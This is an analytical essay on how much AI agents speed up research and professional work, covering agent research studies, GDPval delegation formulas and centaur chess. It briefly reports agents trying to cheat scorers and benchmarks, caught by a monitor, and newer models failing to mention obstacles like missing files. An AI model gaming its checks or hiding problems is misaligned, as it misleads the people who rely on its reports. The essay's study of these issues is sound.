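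The study still shows that repeated attempts have become cheap. On the four behaviours where a human idea scored above zero without harming the model's abilities, the agents overtook the best such idea after 8.6 hours on average. Five agents cost about $170 for that time at $4 an hour each, not counting chips. Eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so one more idea at the start made little difference. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups read the same published literature. The choice of benchmarks, which people had selected and validated before the agents began, mattered much more. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their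 methods didn't generalise.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions that have no score to improve. Both came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution, and later reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. This setup resembles a researcher delegating a whole project.

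One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own use, and a separate budget for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to work around a bug in the agents' scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

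The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. They objected that the agent in the personality paper seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand and used a small training set without justifying it. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent instead proposed a method that did worse on real changes in the data than on artificial ones. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

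The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the ones the authors had started with. But the agents rejected them after small, weak experiments and moved on to less interesting hypotheses. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and spent the rest of its time on a paper about why they didn't work. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

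The agents also had other AI models review their drafts, and the models raised many of the same objections as the authors. However, the reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and never started again. A researcher who read the first review could have told the agent to get better data and ignore the rest. This might have taken her a few minutes, but nobody has tested whether it would have saved the papers.

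Two failures are weak evidence, because agents that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. The human authors had spent months on their papers, and the agents had to write a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which may have affected how they interpreted the logs.

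They repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, in case the first scaffold had caused the poor results. This time the agent found a dataset with real changes, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The study doesn't include Fable 5 or Opus 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 on Prime Intellect's speedrun, partly because they returned to rejected ideas. It is unclear whether they would do the same without a score to show that an idea was worth retrying.

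### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a smaller part of research judgment, deciding what to do next. It took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

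The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic notes that this is not a fair comparison of people and models, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

At rates of 64% and 20% for the two kinds of moment, researchers would have to be going wrong in at least 68% of moments for the model to give the better suggestion more than half the time overall. The test also has two weaknesses that could favour either the model or the researchers. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out, and the judge was a Claude model.

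A model with these results could still be useful as an adviser. Its advice is more likely to help if a researcher follows it only when she is stuck. If she delegates every decision to it, she also loses the good choices she would have made herself. The gain depends on whether she can tell when she has taken a wrong turn, and the test doesn't measure that.

### What a score predicts for delegation

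An agent's success on scorable problems is good evidence that delegating them saves time, as long as the score captures what the researcher wants. Suppose she spends ten hours writing a scorer, and an agent then does work that would have taken her 50. Her uplift is 5x. If the agent exploits a gap in the scorer and she spends 15 more hours finding and fixing the damage, her uplift falls to 2x. Anthropic's monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the alignment study, and METR had to redesign its speedrun task after agents tried to cheat on early versions.

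We can't learn much from the score about the rest of a researcher's job. If 30% of her time goes to work that a program can score, Amdahl's law limits her overall uplift to 1.43x, however good the agent is. If the share is 60%, the limit is 2.5x, so finding ways to score more of the work could help her more than a better agent. But someone has to decide what to measure and whether an improvement in the score matters. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects fell short mainly in that judgment.

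Anthropic argues that the share is large. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while new ideas as big as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come years apart. Kirgis and colleagues accept that improving well-defined scores might be enough to speed up AI development, but say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Neither gives a figure for the share.

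## GDPval: when handing over a task beats working on it with AI

Most professional work has no automatic score, so someone has to judge whether an AI's result is good enough. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals judge the results. The GDPval paper also gives a formula that converts a model's success rate into time saved. With one more step, the formula shows when to hand a task to AI and when to work on it with AI.

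*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which include law, nursing, film editing and software development but not machine-learning research. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. The tests used 220 of the tasks.

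Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the expert's. OpenAI did not tell them which was which, though they could sometimes tell from the style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, so each result depends partly on who graded it.

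### Speed before and after checking

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as the experts. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) puts the best models at roughly 100 times the experts' speed, but acknowledges that this leaves out the time people spend overseeing and correcting the work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated how long a task would take if a person gave it to the AI, checked the result, and did the task herself if the result wasn't good enough:

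expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the AI's running time, R is the time to check the result, w is the chance that the result is acceptable, and H is the time the person needs to do the task. (H is not the time horizon in METR's formula.) On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12x.

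| AI model | Win rate | Raw speed | Try once, then redo by hand | Keep trying until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that would have slowed people down. Speed hardly matters here, because even if an AI finished instantly, people would still have to deal with the 109 minutes of checking and the failed tasks.

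These speedups are calculated from inputs that could each be off, and nobody in the study worked this way. The experts estimated H themselves, and reviewers corrected the estimates. The 404 minutes also don't match the paper's summary of the same 220 tasks, which gives an average of 9.5 hours. Using 9.5 hours, GPT-5's speedup would be about 1.24x.

R is the time graders took to compare the AI's work with the expert's. A person who delegates has no expert version to compare with, which makes errors harder to spot, but she has only one piece of work to read. The formula leaves out the time she spends writing instructions. GDPval's requests contain all the context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. But people normally check human work too. If every expert's result also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speedup would rise to 1.2x.

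The calculation also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, although the AI models failed more often on longer tasks. Suppose the AI fails on 30% of attempts at a two-hour task and 70% of attempts at a 12-hour task. Multiplying the average length of seven hours by the average failure rate of 50% gives 3.5 hours of redoing per task. The real figure is 4.5 hours, because most of the failures are on the long task.

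### Newer win rates

The most recent GDPval win rates are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert in 84.9% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 in 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they count ties as successes. The 2025 speed table almost certainly does too, even though the paper defines w as the share of results that graders preferred to the expert's. The table's figure for GPT-4o is almost exactly the 12.4% that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* gives as the model's rate of wins and ties combined.

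If checking still takes 109 minutes, a win rate of 84.9% gives a speedup of about 2.4x, ignoring the AI's running time. The win rate has more than doubled since GPT-5, while the speedup has risen from 1.12x to 2.4x. A win rate of 100% would give 3.7x.

OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, a harder internal benchmark with longer projects. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but does not give a win rate against experts.

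Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with AI judges. It rates the models on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Expert work is set at roughly 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 points and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. If the scale works as it does in chess, GPT-5.5 would win about 94% of comparisons with experts and Gemini about 45%, compared with 85% and 67% in OpenAI's own tests. The two versions use different judges and have the AI models work on the tasks differently, so the success rate a particular person sees could be far from either result.

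### Delegation or assistance

If the AI's running time is short enough to ignore, the expected time for a delegated task is

R + (1 − w) × H

Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours and checking the AI's work takes 1.5 hours, close to GDPval's averages. Delegation saves time only if the AI's success rate w is above R/H, or 21%. If the AI succeeds half the time, the task takes five hours on average, a speedup of 1.4x. Even if the AI never failed, the professional would still have to check each result, so the speedup could not exceed 7/1.5, or 4.7x.

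But someone who can delegate to an AI can usually also work with it. Suppose assistance makes her a times as fast, so that the task takes H/a hours. Delegation is faster if

R + (1 − w) × H < H/a

Dividing by H and rearranging gives

w > 1 − 1/a + R/H

If assistance makes her 1.5 times as fast, the task takes her 4.7 hours with AI, and delegation is faster once the AI succeeds more than 55% of the time. Between 21% and 55%, delegating is faster than doing the task by hand but slower than working with AI. In that range, a benchmark that compares agents only with unaided people would make delegation look like the best choice when assistance is faster.

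The rule assumes that she redoes failures without any help, which makes little sense if she has an AI that speeds her up. If she falls back on assistance instead, a failure costs her H/a hours, and delegation is better when

w > a × R/H

This lowers the switching point from 55% to 32%. The table shows both rules for the seven-hour task:

| Speedup from assistance | Success rate needed, redoing failures by hand | Success rate needed, redoing failures with AI |
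|---|---|---|
| 1x | 21% | 21% |
| 1.25x | 41% | 27% |
| 1.5x | 55% | 32% |
| 2x | 71% | 43% |
| 3x | 88% | 64% |
| 4.7x | 100% | 100% |

Using the paper's averages for H and R, and assuming people redo failures by hand, delegation is faster than 1.5x assistance once a model's win rate passes 60%. No model in the 2025 study reached that rate, but every model in OpenAI's April 2026 comparison exceeded it. By this calculation, delegation became faster than 1.5x assistance on GDPval's tasks in less than a year. However, better models also make better assistants. At GPT-5.5's win rate, delegation is faster only if the speedup from assistance is below about 2.4x, and GDPval has no data on that speedup.

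The results vary widely by occupation. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat experts on 81% of tasks for counter and rental clerks, 17% for industrial engineers and 2% for audio and video technicians. With the same H and R, delegating would make the clerks 2.2 times as fast but slow the technicians to 0.8 times their usual speed.

### When checking misses errors

The formula counts every failure as one that the person finds and redoes. In practice, some errors get through, and they can cost more than the task itself. Let k be the average cost of a failure divided by H. The switching point becomes

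w > 1 − (1/a − R/H) / k

Suppose the professional catches 80% of bad results, and each one she misses takes her 21 hours to deal with later, three times the length of the task. The average failure then takes 9.8 hours, so k is 1.4. Delegation becomes faster than working by hand above a 44% success rate instead of 21%, and faster than 1.5x assistance above 68% instead of 55%.

She could check more carefully. If an extra hour let her catch every error, it would be worthwhile only if the AI failed more than 36% of the time. With a more reliable AI, a quick check is better on average, even though some errors get through.

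That reasoning fails when a single mistake can do a lot of damage. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses, and the experts judged about 3% of them catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is about 2% of all its results. The formula gives GPT-5 a saving of 44 minutes per task, but that saving would disappear if people missed one in ten of the catastrophic results and each missed one led to 400 hours of lost time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture such damage.

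AI models can also make errors easier or harder to find. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than earlier models to fail to mention an obstacle they had run into, such as a missing file, according to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex reduced the problem. Good instructions can also prevent some errors before a person sees them. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, it looked at images of its own documents in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points, which is worth about 20 minutes per task.

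### When failures are still useful

GPT-5's work can be useful even when it loses a comparison. The experts who rated its losses judged only 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the human expert's work.

If the person only needs an acceptable result, GPT-5's success rate is therefore about 82% instead of 39%, and its speedup is 2.2x instead of 1.12x. The 82% is probably too high, since other graders would have rejected some of the winning results. Still, the choice of standard could matter almost as much as the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which raised the speedup from 1.12x to 2.4x.

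Even an unacceptable result can be a useful draft. If the professional can repair failures in half the time the task would take by hand, k is 0.5. Delegation then saves more time than 1.5x assistance once the success rate passes 10%, and it saves time over working by hand even if the AI never succeeds. This is an optimistic case. METR estimated that repairing AI-written code took about half as long as writing it by hand, yet developers in its first trial were slower with AI.

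She could also ask the AI to try again. If each attempt had the same chance w of success, regardless of earlier attempts, she would need 1/w attempts on average and spend R/w hours. Delegation would then become faster than 1.5x assistance at w = 32%, the same switching point as when she redoes failures with AI. The last column of the speed table, including GPT-5's 1.39x, is based on this assumption.

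Failures often repeat, though, as GPT-5's did on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. Suppose the AI always succeeds on half the professional's tasks and always fails on the rest. If she asks for a second attempt after each failure, a task takes her 5.75 hours on average, compared with five hours if she gives up on the AI after one failure. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their estimate may understate the gain from retries, because a person can correct the instructions and check faster the second time. Both effects are plausible, but the study has no data on their size.

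### When she does something else while she waits

GPT-5 needed less than five minutes for a typical GDPval task, so it makes little difference whether the professional waits, but it matters when an agent works for hours. If she waits two hours for an agent, a 50% success rate saves her no time, and delegating beats a 1.5x speedup from working with AI only when the success rate is above 83%. If she does other work during those two hours, the threshold falls back to 55%.

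Assistance doesn't give her this saving, because she is busy throughout. Delegation therefore gains an advantage as agents take on longer tasks, and people can gain more by running several agents at once, as some of METR's staff did. But each result still needs 1.5 hours of checking, so her speedup can't exceed 4.7x however many agents she runs. Switching between tasks also takes time, and if it adds 20 minutes per delegated task, the switching point rises from 55% to 60%.

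People can also mix the two ways of working. Researchers at OpenAI often step in while an agent is working, which takes more attention than delegation but can rescue a run that would otherwise fail. The formula doesn't cover this because it includes human work only at the end.

### Applying the rule to research

GDPval's win rates can't be applied to machine-learning research. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, private software or talking to other people, and researchers rely on all three. The rule can still be used with different values for w, R and H.

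The ratio of checking time to working time varies widely in research. If a program measures the result, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a researcher might check seven hours' worth of work in 15 minutes. Handing over the task is then faster than working with AI at a 1.5x speedup if the agent succeeds more than 37% of the time. If she has to rerun experiments for four hours to check a conclusion, the threshold rises to 90%. An agent with a 60% success rate on both kinds of task should do the first alone and only assist with the second.

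If a task takes seven hours to do and 1.5 hours to check, delegating it at OpenAI's success rates would speed up monitoring training runs (79% success) by 2.4x and writing the code that serves models (25% success) by only 1.04x. If working with AI gives a 1.5x speedup, a researcher should delegate the monitoring and write the serving code with AI. The two kinds of work probably don't take equally long to check, though, and OpenAI's success rates don't measure checking time.

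## Centaur chess: how human-computer teams lost their advantage

For some years, teams of people and chess programs beat programs playing alone, even though the programs were already stronger than any person. Now, at least at normal playing speeds, players do better by handing the whole game to a program than by working with it.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player had a PC with a chess engine (a program that chooses moves) and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called this Advanced Chess. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thinks the engines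 cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, since neither player had to worry about blunders. Both players had the same help, so the match could not show whether a team was stronger than an engine alone.

Freestyle chess tournaments allowed human-computer teams to be compared with engines playing alone. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, on the website Playchess. People could enter alone, bring any number of partners and computers, or leave an engine to play by itself.

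In 2005, Hydra, a supercomputer designed only for chess, scored 5.5 points out of 6 against the grandmaster Michael Adams, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. But Kasparov writes that in that year's freestyle tournament, Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had United States ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used four engines on three ordinary computers, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his highly rated partner 2.5–1.5. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. On the Elo scale, a player's expected share of the points is

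1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

where x is the player's rating advantage, a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent could expect about one draw in 160 games. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping the amateurs, and many guessed Kasparov, who denied it.

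Kasparov concluded that the amateurs had won because they were better at directing their computers to look deeply into positions. In his view, weak players with engines and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with engines and a worse process. One tournament can't establish that, since the final would have been tied if one of the amateurs' wins had been a draw. Still, such a large difference in chess skill mattered strikingly little once everyone had engines.

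Later events provide better evidence that some people were consistently good at freestyle. Vasik Rajlich, who co-wrote the engine Rybka, won the third event in 2006 and the sixth in 2007, the second time with his wife Iweta, an international master. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, notes that no team had regained the title before. Rajlich probably knew his engine's weak points better than any rival did.

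In the sixth event, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors without human help finished ahead of every team in the qualifier but came sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2025) reports that a human-machine team consistently took first place in the eight events.

### Regan's comparison of the moves

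Eight tournaments are too few to measure the teams' advantage precisely, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judged the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study, he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse games from the freestyle events and games between engines. He had 850 data points from freestyle, each covering at least 100 moves, and 849 from engines playing alone in the same years. Of the engine data points, 425 came from computer championships and 424 from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines.

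Regan used three measures of quality. The first is the percentage of moves that match Stockfish's choice. The second is the average error, or how much worse each move was than the best one by Stockfish's evaluation, measured in pawns. The third scales down errors that players make when one side is already ahead, because people make larger errors in those positions. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, explain the scaling. When the player to move is ahead and stays ahead, the scaled error is

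ln(1 + value of the best move) − ln(1 + value of the move played)

A mistake that cuts an advantage from half a pawn to zero counts as 0.41, while one that cuts it from 2.5 pawns to 2 counts as only 0.15.

Freestyle did far better on the first measure. It accounted for 8 of the 10 data points with the highest match rates, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Freestyle supplied half of the data, so it would have had about half of each list if teams and engines had played equally well. It also kept its lead when Regan added engines from the five years after the last freestyle event. But on both measures of error, freestyle fell slightly short of half, mainly because of the CEGT engines.

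The CEGT engines had more time per move. They averaged three minutes a move for the first 40 moves, whereas the freestyle time limits allowed between 75 seconds and two minutes a move in a 60-move game. Regan and colleagues also note that average error depends on how tactically challenging a game is, so a team that steered its games into difficult positions could make larger errors and still win more often.

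How often a team matched Stockfish is an imperfect measure of how well it played. Regan's earlier study judged the moves with Rybka 3, and many teams may have matched it partly because they had used older versions of Rybka. Using Stockfish 4 reduces this problem, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed at the time of the tournaments. But a team that consulted several engines and played the move most of them preferred would probably match another engine more often, even if its human members added no judgment. The freestyle data also cover entire tournaments, which allowed engines to play alone, so some of the 850 data points probably don't come from teams.

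Regan has a way of converting the quality of moves into an Elo rating:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × expected error

Regan's method of rating players from their moves is too coarse to measure a team's advantage over an engine. It fits a statistical model to a player's moves, uses the model to predict the player's error on a fixed set of positions, and converts that expected error to a rating. An error of 0.0572 gives a rating of about 2690, and perfect play gives 3571. A team that scored 57% against an engine would be only about 50 points stronger, but Regan's rating of 3080 for the engine Hydra in one 2005 event has a margin of 190 points either way. He also says that the method probably loses resolution before 3100.

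The comparison is therefore good evidence that freestyle players found more of the moves that a much later engine would choose. It doesn't show how much of their advantage came from people and how much from using several engines and computers.

### What people added, and how long it took them

The economist Tyler Cowen, a childhood friend of Regan's, used this research in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, he argued that high-performing teams of people and computers would spread through the whole economy. But that same year he wrote on his blog that such teams might soon lose their advantage.

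Marginal Revolution's post *What are humans still good for?* describes four ways a person can improve on an engine. The person can stop it from wasting time on unpromising lines of play. She can run several engines and have them analyze more deeply the positions where their moves differ. She can manage the clock, for example by making an engine play an obvious recapture at once. She can also study the opening moves stored in an opponent's engine and prepare a trap.

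Cowen expected three of these contributions to become harder as engines improved, and thought comparing engines might last longest. But serious disagreements between strong engines are harder to find and harder to settle. When one engine was known to misjudge blocked pawns and another was better in endgames, a person could choose between them without being able to find the best move herself.

A person needs a few seconds to read what the engines suggest and decide where to look next, and in a fast game the engine could use those seconds to search. Adding people and computers can increase the delay. One freestyle team had four players and six computers, and ChessBase saw a great danger that coordinating them would leave the team permanently short of time. One of the team's players predicted that, with longer thinking time in the third tournament, at most one engine playing alone would reach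 the final.

### When the advantage disappeared

When human-computer teams lost their advantage depends on the time limit. Cowen wrote in 2013 that people had long been unable to help an engine in games lasting 30 or 60 seconds. He thought the best teams were still stronger than engines at 90 minutes a game in about 2008, but might not be in 2013 or 2014. His evidence for the change was a discussion on a forum for users of the Rybka engine, where some participants said that people no longer added anything at 90 minutes but still did when they had a day for each move. Cowen said the question needed more systematic testing.

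Human-computer teams therefore probably lost their advantage in games of about 90 minutes some time after 2008, and perhaps by 2014. The evidence for the earlier date is much better than for the later one. In 2024, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that engines had for years been too strong for a person to gain anything by choosing between them.

Programs can now make that choice. The post quotes a report on an experiment that combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, each trained for a different strategy. If one version got stuck, the system switched to another without human help. It played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at some puzzles that are difficult for chess programs.

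### Correspondence chess and the ceiling of draws

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the main international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines. If people can still add something to engines' play anywhere in chess, it should be here. Nastasio (2018) argues in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that the strongest chess player in the world is a centaur with a dedicated computer and years of research into openings.

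He interviewed Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion. Morrow said that players who merely copy an engine's moves can reach a fairly good rating but not the top. Morrow plays out the engine's suggestions, goes back to look for alternatives, and makes it examine moves it had not considered. He also studies opponents' past games for openings that nobody has properly tested against them. He does not always choose the move the engine rates highest.

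Morrow had used the same computer since 2008 and ranked ninth in the country, which suggests that computing power doesn't decide everything. But his rating compares him with other people who use engines, so it doesn't show that he would beat an unassisted engine with the same hardware and number of days. Such a match would test his claim much better than the fact that people still enjoy correspondence chess.

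Morrow also said that draws were becoming more common because players prepare thoroughly and have effectively solved some openings. He expected that within 25 years a cautious player with a good database and the strongest engine would play almost perfectly.

Draws limit how much higher a team can be rated than an engine. Regan suggests that they also put a ceiling on chess ratings. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against any opponent, even a perfect opponent can score only 99% against that player, and so can't be rated more than about 800 points higher. The same reasoning applies to teams. Suppose an engine playing alone draws 90% of its games against a team and loses the rest. The team scores 55%, so it is rated 35 points higher. If the engine draws 98%, the team is rated only seven points higher, even if a person has improved every move the team plays.

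Correspondence results are therefore no longer a good way to tell whether people add nothing or add something that rarely wins a game. Consistent with this, Morrow's most confident prediction was that AlphaZero would not beat him in a correspondence game, and he didn't claim that he would win.

### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein used programs to test whether a weaker chess partner can still help a stronger one. Maia, a program trained on human games, stood in for a person rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. The team played any move that both programs chose, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they differed.

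In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish with each manager:

| Player or manager | Share of points scored |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a strong chess engine as manager | 48% to 50% |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 54% |
| Team, with an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

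The strong engine would have scored 94% if it had chosen its own moves, but as a manager it raised the team only to 50%. It judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although its weaker partners would. The trained manager did better without being taught the rules of chess or seeing the suggested moves. It had learned from the results which partner tended to do better in which positions. This supports the view of some freestyle players that knowing an engine's strengths mattered more than being good at chess.

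Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still helped when the gap in strength was smallest, but at the two larger gaps neither could make the team better than Leela alone. The oracle still could, though it seldom chose Maia's moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few decisions mattered a great deal and were hard to identify.

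The oracle is not a realistic partner, because it knew exactly how the opponent would reply. The experiment also left out most of what freestyle players did, since the manager could not ask for a deeper search or prepare an opening. Still, it suggests that people lost their advantage because, as engines improved, the positions where a person could help became rarer, and finding those positions became harder than choosing the right move in them.

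### Teams outside chess

Freestyle chess is one game, and most of the evidence about it comes from a few years. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies of people working with AI in many fields. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, according to The Brighter Side's *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?*, and provided 370 separate effects.

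Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), according to the abstract in The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. If results follow a bell curve, the average team beat only about 41% of the results that the better of the two achieved alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that the teams' worse performance was the group's most surprising finding.

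The teams generally did better than people alone, so the result does not mean that AI made people worse at their work. Suppose a person gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI gets 90%, and the two together get 85%. The AI has helped the person, but she would get more diagnoses right by letting it decide. A person's uplift can therefore be well above 1x even when the team does worse than the AI alone.

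Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams outperformed the people when the people were better, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Chess followed a similar pattern, except that freestyle teams beat engines that were already much stronger than their human members, so a stronger AI doesn't always make the person a burden. Freestyle players had strong reasons to learn where their engines went wrong, while the people in many short experiments probably had little chance to.

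The kind of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the human or the computer working alone on tasks that involved decisions, such as spotting faked images or forecasting demand. They gained significantly more on content-creation tasks than on decision tasks, but that does not by itself establish that they beat the better of the two at creating content. Machine-learning research includes both kinds of task, since writing code and papers creates content and choosing the next experiment is a decision.

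Vaccaro and colleagues warn that publication bias and differences between the studies may have affected the results. Most of the experiments also took place before people could hand over hours of work to an agent, and many tested an AI that gave advice on a single question.

Only one of two later experiments fits the pattern. In CentaurEval, people did better than the AI alone, and human-AI teams did better still. In the large reproducibility trial, people did better than AI-led teams, but AI assistance did not measurably improve their results.

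### How far chess resembles research

Chess suggests that people may still have something to add after AI beats them on a benchmark. Kasparov dates the end of interesting contests between people and computers to about 2004. Human-computer teams were still ahead of engines in 2008, and if Cowen's later date is right, they stayed ahead for about ten years after people had fallen behind. The chess period doesn't show how long a similar one would last in research, because its length depended on how fast engines improved and how much people could learn about them.

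The end of the centaur period is harder to apply to research, because chess has a clear result. Developers can test a change to an engine over thousands of games and keep it if it scores better. Some research is like this, including the NanoGPT speedrun, but in the two NeurIPS projects the agents had no such measure of which idea deserved another attempt.

Chess also has a fixed goal, while researchers constantly choose between problems, drop projects, and change what they are trying to find out. Chess players whose moves no longer help have nothing else to contribute to the game, but a researcher whose coding adds nothing can spend her time choosing experiments. Her uplift may therefore keep rising after agents have taken over the coding.

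Research has no known equivalent of the draw in chess. As engines approach perfect play, a better move changes the result less often, but a better research idea can still matter a great deal, however good the existing methods are. Individual benchmarks do have ceilings, and agents have already reached CORE-Bench's. But researchers are still useful when an agent can reproduce every paper, because someone has to find out whether the papers are right.

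Freestyle tournaments also measured the strength of play, not the time people spent on it. If an engine plays as well alone as with a person, the team has no advantage, but the person saves all the time she would have spent playing. She could supervise ten games in the time that one used to take. Tournament results would show no gain from this, while a study of uplift would show a very large one. Delegation therefore became the better way to use an engine when teams lost their advantage. In research, this could happen while teams still have an advantage, because a researcher may reasonably delegate a task that she could do slightly better with AI, as long as the hours she saves are worth more than the lost quality.

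The effect of time limits in chess probably carries over best to AI research. At any given engine strength, people lost their advantage first in fast games and kept it longest when they had days to think. When an agent makes hundreds of small changes to a training script, a person has little chance to improve any one of them. Choosing which experiment should get a month of computing power is more like a correspondence game, because the decision matters enough to justify spending a few hours checking where the AI's recommendation could be wrong.

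## OpenAI and Anthropic: how much research is handed over

Chess tournaments showed when human help stopped improving engines' play. AI research has no such contest, so the closest evidence is what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their own staff use agents. These self-reported figures suggest that by autumn 2026, delegating to agents was probably faster than working with them for monitoring training runs and answering technical questions, while working with them was still faster for most coding and nearly all planning.

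### OpenAI's research intern

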